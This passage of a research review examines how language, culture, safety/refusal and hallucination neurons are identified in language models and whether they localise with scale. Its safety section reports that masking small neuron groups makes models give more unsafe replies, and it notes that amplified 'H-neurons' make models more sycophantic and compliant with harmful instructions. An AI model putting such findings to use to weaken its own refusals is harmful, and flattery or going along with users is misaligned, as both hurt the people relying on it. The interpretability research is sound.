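| Japanese | 582 | 1,435 | 5,216 |
| All seven languages, counting shared neurons more than once | 5,024 | 8,238 | 34,527 |
| 1 percent of the model's neurons | 3,523 | 5,530 | 22,938 |
| Languages per labelled neuron | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

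Measured by the average number of languages per labelled neuron, language neurons are about as specialised in the 70B model as in the 7B model. The average rises slightly with size, so it doesn't support Tang and colleagues' claim that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language rather than two or more. They based that claim on how damage spread between languages when they switched neurons off.

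A better comparison would fix the entropy threshold instead of the percentage of neurons. If researchers counted the neurons with an entropy below 0.4 in each model, for example, both the count and the share could vary between models. Even reporting the entropy at the 1 percent cut-off would help, because a lower value in larger models would mean their most specialised neurons were more selective.

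### Why English has the fewest

English has far fewer neurons of its own than any other language in all three LLaMA-2 models, although it makes up 89.7 percent of their training data. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer specialised neurons. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, also found the fewest for English in six other models. They suggest that heavy training on English produces broad, distributed features. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, propose that models give more capacity to languages with less training data, such as Persian and Danish.

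The method may account for much of the difference. Entropy measures whether a neuron is active on one language and not on others, so a neuron that the model uses for every language is never labelled as English. A low count of English-specific neurons therefore doesn't mean that few neurons handle English. If LLaMA-2 processes other languages partly through representations it learned from English, most of the neurons it uses for English will also be active on other languages. Tang and colleagues have some evidence that it does, because when they shifted sentence representations from one language towards another, the match was closest when the target was English.

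A comparison with BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, suggests that training data matters more than size. English makes up about a third of BLOOM's data. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the layer counts add up to 445 English neurons, or 0.09 percent of the model's neurons. The share is 0.027 percent in LLaMA-2 7B and only 0.036 percent in LLaMA-2 70B. The comparison isn't exact, because Tang and colleagues left Japanese out for BLOOM, and entropy depends on which languages are included.

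The amount of training data doesn't fully explain how many neurons a language has either. Indonesian makes up 1.4 percent of BLOOM's training data and has 2,823 neurons, while Vietnamese makes up 3 percent and has only 551, fewer than Chinese, French or Spanish.

### Shared neurons in newer models

Languages can also share neurons. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares shared and language-exclusive neurons in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The paper defines a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, so its neurons include parts of attention layers as well as MLP neurons. A neuron counts as related to a language if removing it noticeably changes the output on every test sentence in that language.

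Units related to all six of the languages tested are "shared". For each language, the remaining related units are "exclusive", so a unit that serves five of the six languages still counts as exclusive. The measure of sharing is

$$\text{shared neuron ratio} = \frac{\text{number of shared units}}{\text{average number of exclusive units per language}}$$

For example, a model with 3,000 shared units and an average of 2,000 exclusive ones has a shared-to-exclusive ratio of 1.5. In practice, the two groups were similar in size, each about 0.3 percent of a model's units.

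Models with better multilingual ability had a higher ratio. To separate this from the effect of size, Chen and colleagues grouped models of similar size from the same family, such as the 7B versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. The ratio rose with each generation and correlated with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics (0.92 on average). The correlation is imprecise because each group contains only a few models, but size can't explain the rise within a group.

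It could have several other causes that also vary with release date. Newer generations usually train on more text, with more of it in languages other than English, and developers change their methods at the same time. To identify the cause, researchers would have to train models of one size on different amounts and mixtures of text.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each kind of unit matters. They removed a group of units and divided the resulting rise in perplexity by the number of units removed. In the Qwen1.5 models and the first LLaMA, shared and exclusive units mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, the rise per unit was often several orders of magnitude larger for shared units. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of abstract thought that doesn't depend on any particular language.

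Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it grows exponentially with prediction error. If removing one group of units raises the error from 2 to 3, perplexity rises from about 7 to 20. If removing another group raises the error from 2 to 10, perplexity rises from about 7 to 22,000. The second increase is eight times the first when measured by error, but over 1,700 times the first when measured by perplexity. The shared units may also do basic processing required for all text rather than anything specific to reasoning, and the same may be true of the attention heads in Qwen2.5's first layer.

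One of their comparisons does suggest an effect of size. For a training experiment, they chose Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as models in which shared units had low, medium and high importance. Release date can't explain this order, because the two smaller models came out after the largest. But Meta made the smaller ones partly by pruning the 8B model, and pruning may itself have affected the units. If the trend is real, larger models rely more on units that serve every language, though they may have just as many neurons for particular languages.

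### Neurons for cultures

Namazifard and Galke applied the entropy method to culture. They collected 85 million tokens of proverbs, poems, survey answers, social norms and other material from six cultures, and labelled the 1 percent of neurons whose activity varied most between the cultures. They then excluded from this set the neurons that the same method had labelled for each culture's language, which left 56.7 percent of the culture neurons on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only the remaining neurons did 76 percent as much damage on the culture texts as switching off all the culture neurons.

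It is less certain that the remaining neurons encode culture. The German cultural material is mostly in German, so a neuron that narrowly misses the 1 percent cut-off for the German language can appear only on the culture list. The language neurons were also identified using Wikipedia text, while the cultural texts include slang, idioms and poetry, so a neuron for informal German would look like a neuron for German culture. Testing the neurons on descriptions of German customs written in other languages would help separate language from culture.

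The totals in this study show how much a count can depend on procedure. Namazifard and Galke report 3,523 neurons for Llama-2-7B, 4,588 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7,373 for Gemma-3-12B, each of which is 1 percent of the model's MLP neurons. For Qwen2.5-7B they report 1,004, although 1 percent of that model's 530,432 neurons would be about 5,300. The reported number matches 1 percent of 28 layers times 3,584, the width of the residual stream, so they may have counted the wrong units for this model. A reader comparing the four totals could easily conclude that Qwen encodes languages and cultures in unusually few neurons.

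### Are language neurons more localized in small models?

Rahmanisa and colleagues make the most direct claim about size. They used the entropy method to find language neurons in small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs (a family built for Southeast Asian languages), covering 18 languages. They then raised the neurons' activations to levels typical of the target language, rather than switching the neurons off. In the small models, this made an answer in the target language more likely relative to the original one in about 90 percent of cases.

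The researchers suggest that smaller models may have more localized language neurons, based on two results. When they amplified the wrong language's neurons, prediction error rose more in smaller models. Translation also improved more consistently in smaller models when the researchers amplified the right language's neurons.

Other results from the same study suggest the opposite. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, amplifying the wrong language's neurons lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.2 points on average, but the 0.5B version's by only 3.4. The larger Gemma model also lost more accuracy than the smaller one, while the two SeaLLMs models lost about the same amount. These results don't show that larger models are more localized either, because small models do worse on such tests to begin with and have less accuracy to lose.

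The researchers labelled 1 percent of the neurons in each model, so the group they amplified in Qwen2.5-7B should be about four and a half times as large as the one in the 0.5B version. The choice of languages also affects which neurons are selected. Because the list includes French, Italian and Portuguese, a neuron that responds to Romance languages in general has high entropy and is unlikely to be selected. If French were the only one of the three on the list, the same neuron could be labelled a French neuron.

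## Do safety behaviour and hallucination depend on a smaller share of neurons in larger models?

Researchers can check whether a neuron tracks French by reading the passages that activate it. Refusing a dangerous request and making up an answer are behaviours rather than properties of the text, so researchers look for the neurons behind them by comparing a model's activations when it does and doesn't behave that way. The reported share ranges from about 5 percent of a model's neurons to a thousandth of a percent. Most of this variation comes from how researchers define and select the neurons, not from model size.

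### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons whose activity changes most with safety training. They used Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, then trained a copy further on pairs of replies that people had compared for harmfulness. This training adjusted only a multiplier on each neuron's activation. Each neuron's input weights and output vector stayed the same, so it had the same role in the copy as in the original.

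The researchers had the original model reply to 200 prompts, ran both versions over the same text, and recorded every neuron's activation at each token. A neuron's change score is the typical size of the difference:

$$\text{change score} = \sqrt{\text{average of } (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{safety-trained}})^2}$$

A neuron whose activation differs by 0.3 on half the tokens and not at all on the rest scores 0.21.

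To test whether the top-scoring neurons affect safety, they copied activations from the safety-trained model into the original one. For each new token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, replaced the chosen neurons' activations in the original model with those from that run, and used the original model to generate the token. They repeated this until the reply was complete, because a reply's safety can rarely be judged from one token.

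Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained models into the original models recovered over 90 percent of the safety-trained models' safety performance on one test. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The 90 percent figure appears to compare raw scores, which overstates the effect because the original models already had some of that score. On this test, where lower scores are safer, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with the copied activations and −13.6 after safety training. Copying therefore reached 93 percent of the final score but produced 81 percent of the improvement. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, copying produced between 71 and 82 percent of the improvement in the three models.

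The 20,000 neurons are 5.7 percent of all neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. These shares differ only because Chen and colleagues selected the same number of neurons from models of different sizes. Most of the 20,000 changed only slightly. In Llama 2, 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, while the cut-off for the top 20,000 was around 0.035.

The training method may also have made safety look more dependent on neurons than it usually is. Developers' safety training can normally change any weight in a model, including those in attention layers. The training in this study could act only through MLP neurons, so the improvement had to come from them.

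### Most of these neurons also affect helpfulness

When the researchers repeated the search with models trained to be more helpful, about 15,000 neurons appeared on both lists. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful version of Llama 2 into the safe version raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and made its safety score 9.7 points worse. The other two models showed the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training tends to make models less helpful because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

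So these neurons are not very selective for safety, and their output vectors don't look related to it either. Among the top ten in Llama 2, one promotes words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. Some may control tone or phrasing, which both kinds of training change. But the rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlated much less with the safety ranking, so these are not just neurons that any further training would alter.

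### Other definitions give other shares

A second approach compares a single model's responses to harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't need a second version of the model. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, studied three models of 8 to 11 billion parameters that accept both images and text. They scored each neuron by its average activation multiplied by the length of its output vector. In every layer, they kept the neurons that scored in the top 3 percent on harmful requests but not on harmless ones.

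Masking the remaining safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B made the model much less safe than masking random ones did. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose from 20 to 58 percent when the harm was mainly in the text, and from 31 to 51 percent when it was mainly in the image. Scores on multilingual mathematics were the same with either set masked, so the safety neurons were fairly selective as a group.

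The number of safety neurons left after discarding the overlap also varied between the ten languages tested, and the model gave fewer unsafe replies in languages with more of them (a correlation of −0.81 for image risks and −0.70 for text risks). These correlations come from only ten languages in one model, and they could reflect the amount of training data in each language rather than an effect of the neurons.

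Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, defined safety neurons by what they write. They used pairs of prompts that differ by one word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. The refusal direction $d$ is the average residual stream during replies to the harmful prompts minus the average during replies to the harmless ones. A neuron's score is how far it pushes the stream in that direction:

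$$\text{score} = \text{average of } a \, (w_{\text{out}} \cdot d)$$

Strengthening the top-scoring neurons made all six tested models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, safer under attack. When the researchers also strengthened related attention heads, the average rate of safe replies rose from 43.2 to 69.7 percent, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.7 percent. The score only ranks the neurons, and the researchers chose to test groups of 1, 2 and 3 percent.

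*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of neurons that are consistently important when a model handles harmful queries below 1 percent. *Tripwire* (2026) takes the top 2,500 neurons in each of three models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest share, but it counts only neurons that individually had a statistically detectable effect on whether a reply opened with a stock refusal such as "I cannot".

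| Study | Parameters | What counts as a safety neuron | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | Activation changes most with safety training | 2.9–5.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8–11 billion | Much more prominent on harmful requests than on harmless ones | Under 3% |
| Chu and colleagues | 4–8 billion | Pushes the stream in the refusal direction | 1–3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7–13 billion | Consistently important for handling harmful queries | Under 1% |
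| Li and colleagues | 2–32 billion | Affects the chance of opening with a stock refusal | About 0.01% or less |

The table doesn't establish that safety depends on a smaller share of neurons in larger models. The lowest share comes from the study with the largest models, but the shares differ by a factor of several hundred even among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Chen, Shi and Chu and their colleagues also chose the size of the groups they tested, so their shares would have been similar in models ten times as large.

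### Refusal neurons from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Li and colleagues provide better evidence about model size because they applied one method to ten vision-language models. They found between 48 and 130 neurons per model for refusing harmful text. They count a neuron's gate and input scores as separate units and include attention outputs, so their totals aren't exactly counts of MLP neurons. Two of the model families come in more than one size. The last column shows how much the refusal rate on harmful requests depended on the whole group of neurons.

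| Model | Neurons found | Contribution to refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 33.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 14.5 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 21.0 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 18.5 points |

The number of neurons involved doesn't rise steadily with model size, and the 32B model has several times as many neurons in total as the 2B model, so the share involved falls. Li and colleagues suggest that localization depends on a model's safety training rather than its size.

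However, the neurons found in the larger models explain less of the behaviour. The 48 neurons in the 2B model account for 33 points of refusal, while the 73 in Qwen3-VL-32B account for less than half of that. The larger model might need many more neurons to account for the same 33 points, in which case the count would rise with size.

The search was also more likely to miss neurons in larger models, because each round tested only the 500 most promising candidates, whether the model had 2 or 32 billion parameters. The search ran for three rounds in each model, and the later rounds looked for backup neurons that matter only when the first ones are inactive. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round still found 30 neurons, about as many as the second, so the search probably missed some.

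Some of these neurons may control how a model refuses rather than whether it does. In Qwen3.5-9B, on questions not used to find the neurons, they accounted for 30.5 percentage points of the rate of stock refusal phrases but only 7.5 points of the actual refusal rate. Without them, the model often still refused, but with different wording. This is unsurprising, because the search scored neurons by their effect on the first token of a refusal.

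The type of input made more difference than model size. When the harm was in an image and the text was neutral, the same search found at most nine neurons in any model. In Gemma-4-31B it found none, although the model gave stock refusals to over 90 percent of these images. Refusals of harmful images therefore seem to depend on many neurons that each have too small an effect for this method to detect.

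### Neurons that predict a made-up answer

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict when this will happen. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. They then measured how much of its layer's output each neuron $j$ supplied:

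$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\text{length of } a_j \, w_{\text{out},j}}{\text{length of the whole layer's output}}$$

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.3 and the layer's total output has length 10, the neuron's contribution is 0.03. This measure is better than activation alone because a strongly active neuron with a short output vector has little effect on the residual stream. The researchers averaged each neuron's contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply.

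They then trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong replies from everything else, which should exclude neurons that respond to any answer, right or wrong. With a weight $\theta_j$ for each neuron, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute value of each weight, so training sets most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

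The next table gives their share in six models and an approximate count, which is the share multiplied by the model's total number of neurons. The accuracies are for detecting wrong answers to new trivia questions, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Share | Count | Accuracy with H-neurons | Accuracy with as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 160 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
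| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 13 | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 35 | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 240 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 9 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 23 | 82.7% | 68.4% |

The share and number of neurons show no consistent trend with model size. From the smaller to the larger model, both fall sharply in Mistral and rise in Gemma, while in Llama the share falls but the number rises.

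The researchers also chose $\lambda$ separately for each model, picking the value that gave the best combination of detection accuracy and trivia performance with the selected neurons suppressed. A model that still does well on trivia with more neurons suppressed can therefore have more neurons selected, even if hallucination is no more spread out in it.

Detection improved with model size in all three families. But in Llama, accuracy from random neurons rose almost as much as accuracy from H-neurons. This suggests that signs of a wrong answer become easier to detect across the whole network, not only in the H-neurons.

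H-neurons affect more than false answers. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, drop correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to go along with the user. Compliance rose about a quarter more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Because the groups of neurons differ in size, this difference doesn't show whether a single neuron has less effect in a larger model.

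### The same model can give different lists

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. They used general trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open).

Hallucinations were still detectable. In Gemma, a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one 81 percent of the time on trivia, 97 percent on biomedical questions and 63 percent on search questions. But the trivia classifier used nine neurons, compared with about 35 in Gao and colleagues' study of the same model. The two groups labelled replies differently and used different penalties, which changed the share of neurons about fourfold, more than the difference between the small and large Gemma models.

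Suppressing the neurons as a group also had a small effect, lowering Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 percent. Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce these effects.

If the neurons caused hallucination, we might expect suppressing them to raise accuracy, but accuracy fell, possibly because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including those that predict correct answers. They also marked "I don't know" as incorrect, so a model that became less willing to guess would lose accuracy without hallucinating more.

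The lists of selected neurons were much less reliable than detection. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets in Gemma, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When the researchers resampled the training examples, the average overlap between two lists (the neurons on both divided by the neurons on either) was 0.45 to 0.69. An overlap of 0.47 means two lists of ten share about six neurons.

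No neuron was on the lists for all three datasets. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but the search and biomedical lists shared none. Even so, the classifier trained on search questions ranked wrong biomedical answers above correct ones 81 percent of the time, so classifiers with no neurons in common can detect much the same thing.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found less transfer between more varied tasks, including legal reasoning, moral judgement and finding flaws in code. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, their classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.783 on the task they were trained for and 0.563 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. The gap did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points,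 which was not statistically significant.

Some classifiers did far worse than chance on a new task, such as one trained on code that scored 0.21 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which signal an error in one domain can signal a correct answer in another. A simpler possibility is that the neurons track particular answers, since several of the tasks offer only a few fixed ones. If a model wrongly answers "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another, a neuron that tracks "yes" will predict errors on the first and correct answers on the second.

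Their counts also varied within a single model. On general-knowledge questions, asking Phi-3.5-mini to think step by step raised the number of selected neurons from 71 to 171, while the same instruction lowered it from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B.

### Why a sparse classifier picks one neuron from many

The L1 penalty can lead the classifier to select only a few neurons even when many carry the same signal. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty is $2\lambda$ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets a weight of 1. If one neuron is even slightly more active in the training examples, it needs less weight to produce the same effect, so the penalty is lowest when the classifier uses that neuron alone. With a different sample of examples, the classifier may select the other neuron.

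An L2 penalty instead uses the sum of the squared weights. A single weight of 2 adds $4\lambda$ to the loss, while two weights of 1 add $2\lambda$ in total, so the classifier spreads its weight over both neurons. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty and took an equally long list of top neurons, it included at most a quarter of the original neurons. We would expect this if the original neurons represented larger groups.

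This could make a concept look more localized in larger models when it isn't. For example, a small model might have 100,000 neurons, 10 of which carry nearly the same signal about wrong answers, and a large model might have 1,000,000, 100 of which do. The share that carries the signal is 0.01 percent in both. If the classifier picks one neuron from each group, the reported share falls tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001 percent. Real neurons are noisier than this, so a classifier would probably keep several from each group, but it could still miss most of them.

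Researchers could avoid this error by counting every neuron that correlates strongly with a selected one, or by removing the selected neurons and repeating the search until detection fails. No one appears to have done either for hallucination across several sizes of one model family.

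## Where in a network's depth do concept neurons sit, and does that shift in larger models?

Forty neurons that respond to French are easier to monitor if they are all in one layer than if they are spread across forty layers. A probe limited to one layer, like those of Gurnee and colleagues, would find the first group but miss most of the second.

Layer numbers are a poor way to compare positions in models of different sizes. The sixth layer is the last in Pythia-70M but less than a fifth of the way through the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B. Relative depth, the fraction of the way through the network, is usually better. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) looks at which texts have the most similar activations in each layer, and finds that separately trained models go through much the same sequence of representations. The match is only rough. One of its examples pairs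 layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 31 percent of the way through, with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about 48 percent of the way through. A small difference in relative depth between two models is therefore weak evidence that concept neurons have shifted.

### Two-word phrases in Pythia's first layers

Tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning. Pythia's tokeniser keeps "Harvard" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "Har" and "vard", and "social security" has a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues think that early layers largely serve to join tokens into more useful units. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so even the common pairs could easily outnumber a model's neurons.

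The researchers probed for 21 two-word phrases, using text with only one of the two words as negative examples. Many single neurons separated the phrases from the negative examples almost perfectly, despite being polysemantic. One neuron in the second layer of Pythia-70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those passages would have taken it for a German neuron.

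Adding the activations of several such neurons solves the problem. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security", and each has an activation of 3 on a different phrase that doesn't activate the other two. No single neuron can identify "social security", but the sum is 6 for that phrase and 3 for the others. Gurnee and colleagues got nearly perfect separation by adding the activations of three real neurons from one layer.

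Phrases also suit superposition because they rarely interfere with each other. In the toy models, features that shared a neuron interfered only when they were active together, and a token can complete only one two-word phrase.

The other evidence is a weight statistic that Yan and colleagues later used to compare whole models. Gurnee and colleagues found that large input weights with strongly negative biases, the expected sign of crowding, were most common in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. The crowded region therefore covers more layers in the larger model (eight in Pythia-6.9B, compared with one or two in Pythia-70M) but about the same fraction of its depth.

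However, a neuron reserved for a single phrase could have the same kind of weights. If each of the two words adds 10 to its score and its bias is −15, the score is 5 when both words are present and −5 when only one is. The weights are good evidence that early layers combine tokens, but the fact that unrelated phrases activate the same neuron is better evidence that phrases share neurons.

Neurons for the wider context, such as the language of a passage, were mostly in the middle layers and looked much more selective. One neuron in the seventh of Pythia-1B's 16 layers is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such a feature is important enough to get its own neuron. It is also harder to store in superposition, because a model has to infer it from many small clues and it can be active at the same time as many other features.

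### Early layers from 125 million to 66 billion parameters

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found a different pattern in Meta's OPT models. These use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. In the first half of the network, many neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. The proportion of these "dead" neurons rose with model size and passed 70 percent in some layers of the 66B model, leaving fewer than about 11,000 of the 36,864 neurons in each of those layers in use. A concept's share of the working neurons there could be more than three times its share of all neurons.

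The live neurons in these layers were more selective in larger models. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for 95 percent of its activations and it fired at least 95 percent of the times those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The number of detectors grew with model size and reached 5,351 in the 66B model, about 0.2 percent of its neurons. Larger models also had more neurons specialised for two- and three-token phrases, and the gap between small and large models was wider for these neurons than for token detectors.

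Over 80 percent of the detectors push the residual stream away from the word that activates them. For example, the "school" neuron makes "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely and "school" less likely. The stream starts by representing the current token and must end up predicting the next one, so removing the current word may be part of that change.

Detectors also appear earlier in larger models. In models below 13 billion parameters, their number rises over the first layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion or more already have many in the first layer. This is the clearest sign of a shift with scale, and it doesn't depend on how we measure depth, because the first layer is the start of any network. The boundary between layers with dead neurons and layers without them stays near the middle, around layer 6 of 12 in the smallest model and layer 32 of 64 in the largest.

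Early layers are where features share neurons most in Pythia, but where the most neurons are dead in OPT. The results differ partly because the studies looked for different things. A large model has enough neurons to give many single tokens their own, but there are far too many phrases to do the same for them. The largest OPT model is also almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues tested. In addition, a layer can contain some token detectors even if most of its live neurons respond to a mixture of features.

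The dead neurons are harder to explain, because a model that is short of neurons should not leave most of a layer unused. They may result from a failure of training rather than spare capacity. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, so training cannot easily make it active again. Voita and colleagues also suggest that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample, which would make them extremely selective rather than dead.

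Details of a model's design can matter more than its size. The 350M OPT model lacked the dead neurons and specialisation found in both smaller and larger models. It applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before. Cammarata describes a similar case in InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

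No one appears to have repeated the OPT comparison on a family of gated models. Activations in these models are rarely exactly zero, so researchers would first have to decide how weak an activation must be to count as inactive.

### Neurons for position become less exact

Some OPT neurons respond to where a token is in the text, whatever the text is about. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how much a neuron's activity depends on position. If $f_t$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position $t$, $f$ is its average over all $T$ positions, and

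$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \ln\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

then a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that is active half the time at every position scores 0. The researchers kept neurons that scored above 0.05.

In the second layer of the 125M OPT model, ten neurons are each active in a repeating series of position ranges. The ranges are shifted copies of each other, and all ten neurons are needed to cover the 2,048 positions. This was the most common type of position neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters. It was absent from the larger ones, where position neurons had broader patterns, such as being active only before or after a certain point. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) also lists position neurons among those that recur across GPT-2 models.

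Selectivity for exact position falls with scale, while selectivity for words rises. Voita and colleagues think larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. But when they trained a 125M-parameter model, the repeating neurons appeared only late in training, so the larger models might have developed them if trained longer.

### Facts and grammar near the output

Dai and colleagues found BERT's knowledge neurons, the ones with the largest estimated effect on a factual answer, mostly in the top layers. This fitted an older view that language models handle grammar in lower layers and meaning in higher ones. Niu and colleagues object that the same search finds grammar neurons in the top layers too. The plural neuron is in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers and the singular neuron is in the eleventh, so a position near the top doesn't show that a neuron stores facts.

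GPT-2 has a different pattern. The table shows how many neurons Niu and colleagues list for each point of grammar, combining singular with plural and masculine with feminine. A few neurons appear on more than one list and are counted once for each.

| Point of grammar | GPT-2: first layer | GPT-2: layers between | GPT-2: last two | LLaMA-2 7B: first layer | LLaMA-2 7B: layers between | LLaMA-2 7B: last two |
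|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This mouse", "those mice" | 21 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| The same with an adjective between | 1 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Subject and verb | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| "Himself", "herself", "themselves" | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Most of GPT-2's neurons for predicting a noun after "this" or "those" are in the first layer, but nearly all of these drop out of the set when an adjective comes before the noun. This is probably because, without the adjective, "those" is usually the current token when the model predicts the noun, so a first-layer neuron can respond to it directly. With the adjective, attention must first bring the information forward from an earlier token.

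In LLaMA-2 7B, almost all the grammar neurons are in the last two of 32 layers. Two layers are a sixteenth of LLaMA-2's depth but a sixth of GPT-2's, so grammar neurons seem to sit closer to the output in the larger model. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in more than size.

The search method probably favours late layers as well, because neurons near the end write almost directly to the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probes found grammar neurons much earlier in Pythia-6.9B, including one for passive verbs in the ninth of 32 layers and one for most other verbs in the tenth. A model could recognise a verb at that depth and still choose the matching word form near the end.

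For facts, a third method, causal tracing, points to the middle layers. Meng and colleagues, who introduced it, first run a prompt normally and save every activation. They run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. Then they restore the saved activations at one token and layer at a time to see which ones bring the correct answer back.

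Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall a fact and that attention near the top copies it to the output. When Niu and colleagues repeated this causal tracing analysis on GPT-2 XL, they found the same division on average for facts, but the MLP layers also had a second, weaker effect near the top. For subject–verb agreement the order was reversed: attention had its strongest effect around layer 25 of 48, and MLP layers had theirs around layers 30 to 35. Causal tracing restores the output of whole layers, so it can't show how many neurons are involved.

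### Languages at both ends

Tang and colleagues identified language neurons by how unevenly each is active across languages, and found them mainly in the network's first and last layers. They attribute this to early layers converting each language into a shared form and late layers converting the result back into words. Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mostly in the upper layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons for languages mostly in the middle layers, which seems to contradict this, but the two methods may pick out different neurons. The activity measure can label a neuron French if it responds to a few common French words and is rarely active on other languages, even though it misses most French tokens. Such neurons are likely to be near the input and output, where the model processes particular words. A probe on activations averaged over a passage is more likely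 to pick out neurons that stay active throughout it. The models also differ in their training data, so this comparison can't show that language neurons move towards the ends as models grow.

### A neuron's output keeps its meaning across layers

Comparing neurons from different layers makes sense only if the layers represent concepts in similar ways. Many researchers doubted this, because earlier work suggested that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer. If so, two neurons with identical output vectors could represent different concepts if one were in layer 5 and the other in layer 25.

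Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron that adds "John" to the residual stream late in the network would therefore add much the same thing if its output were moved to an earlier layer.

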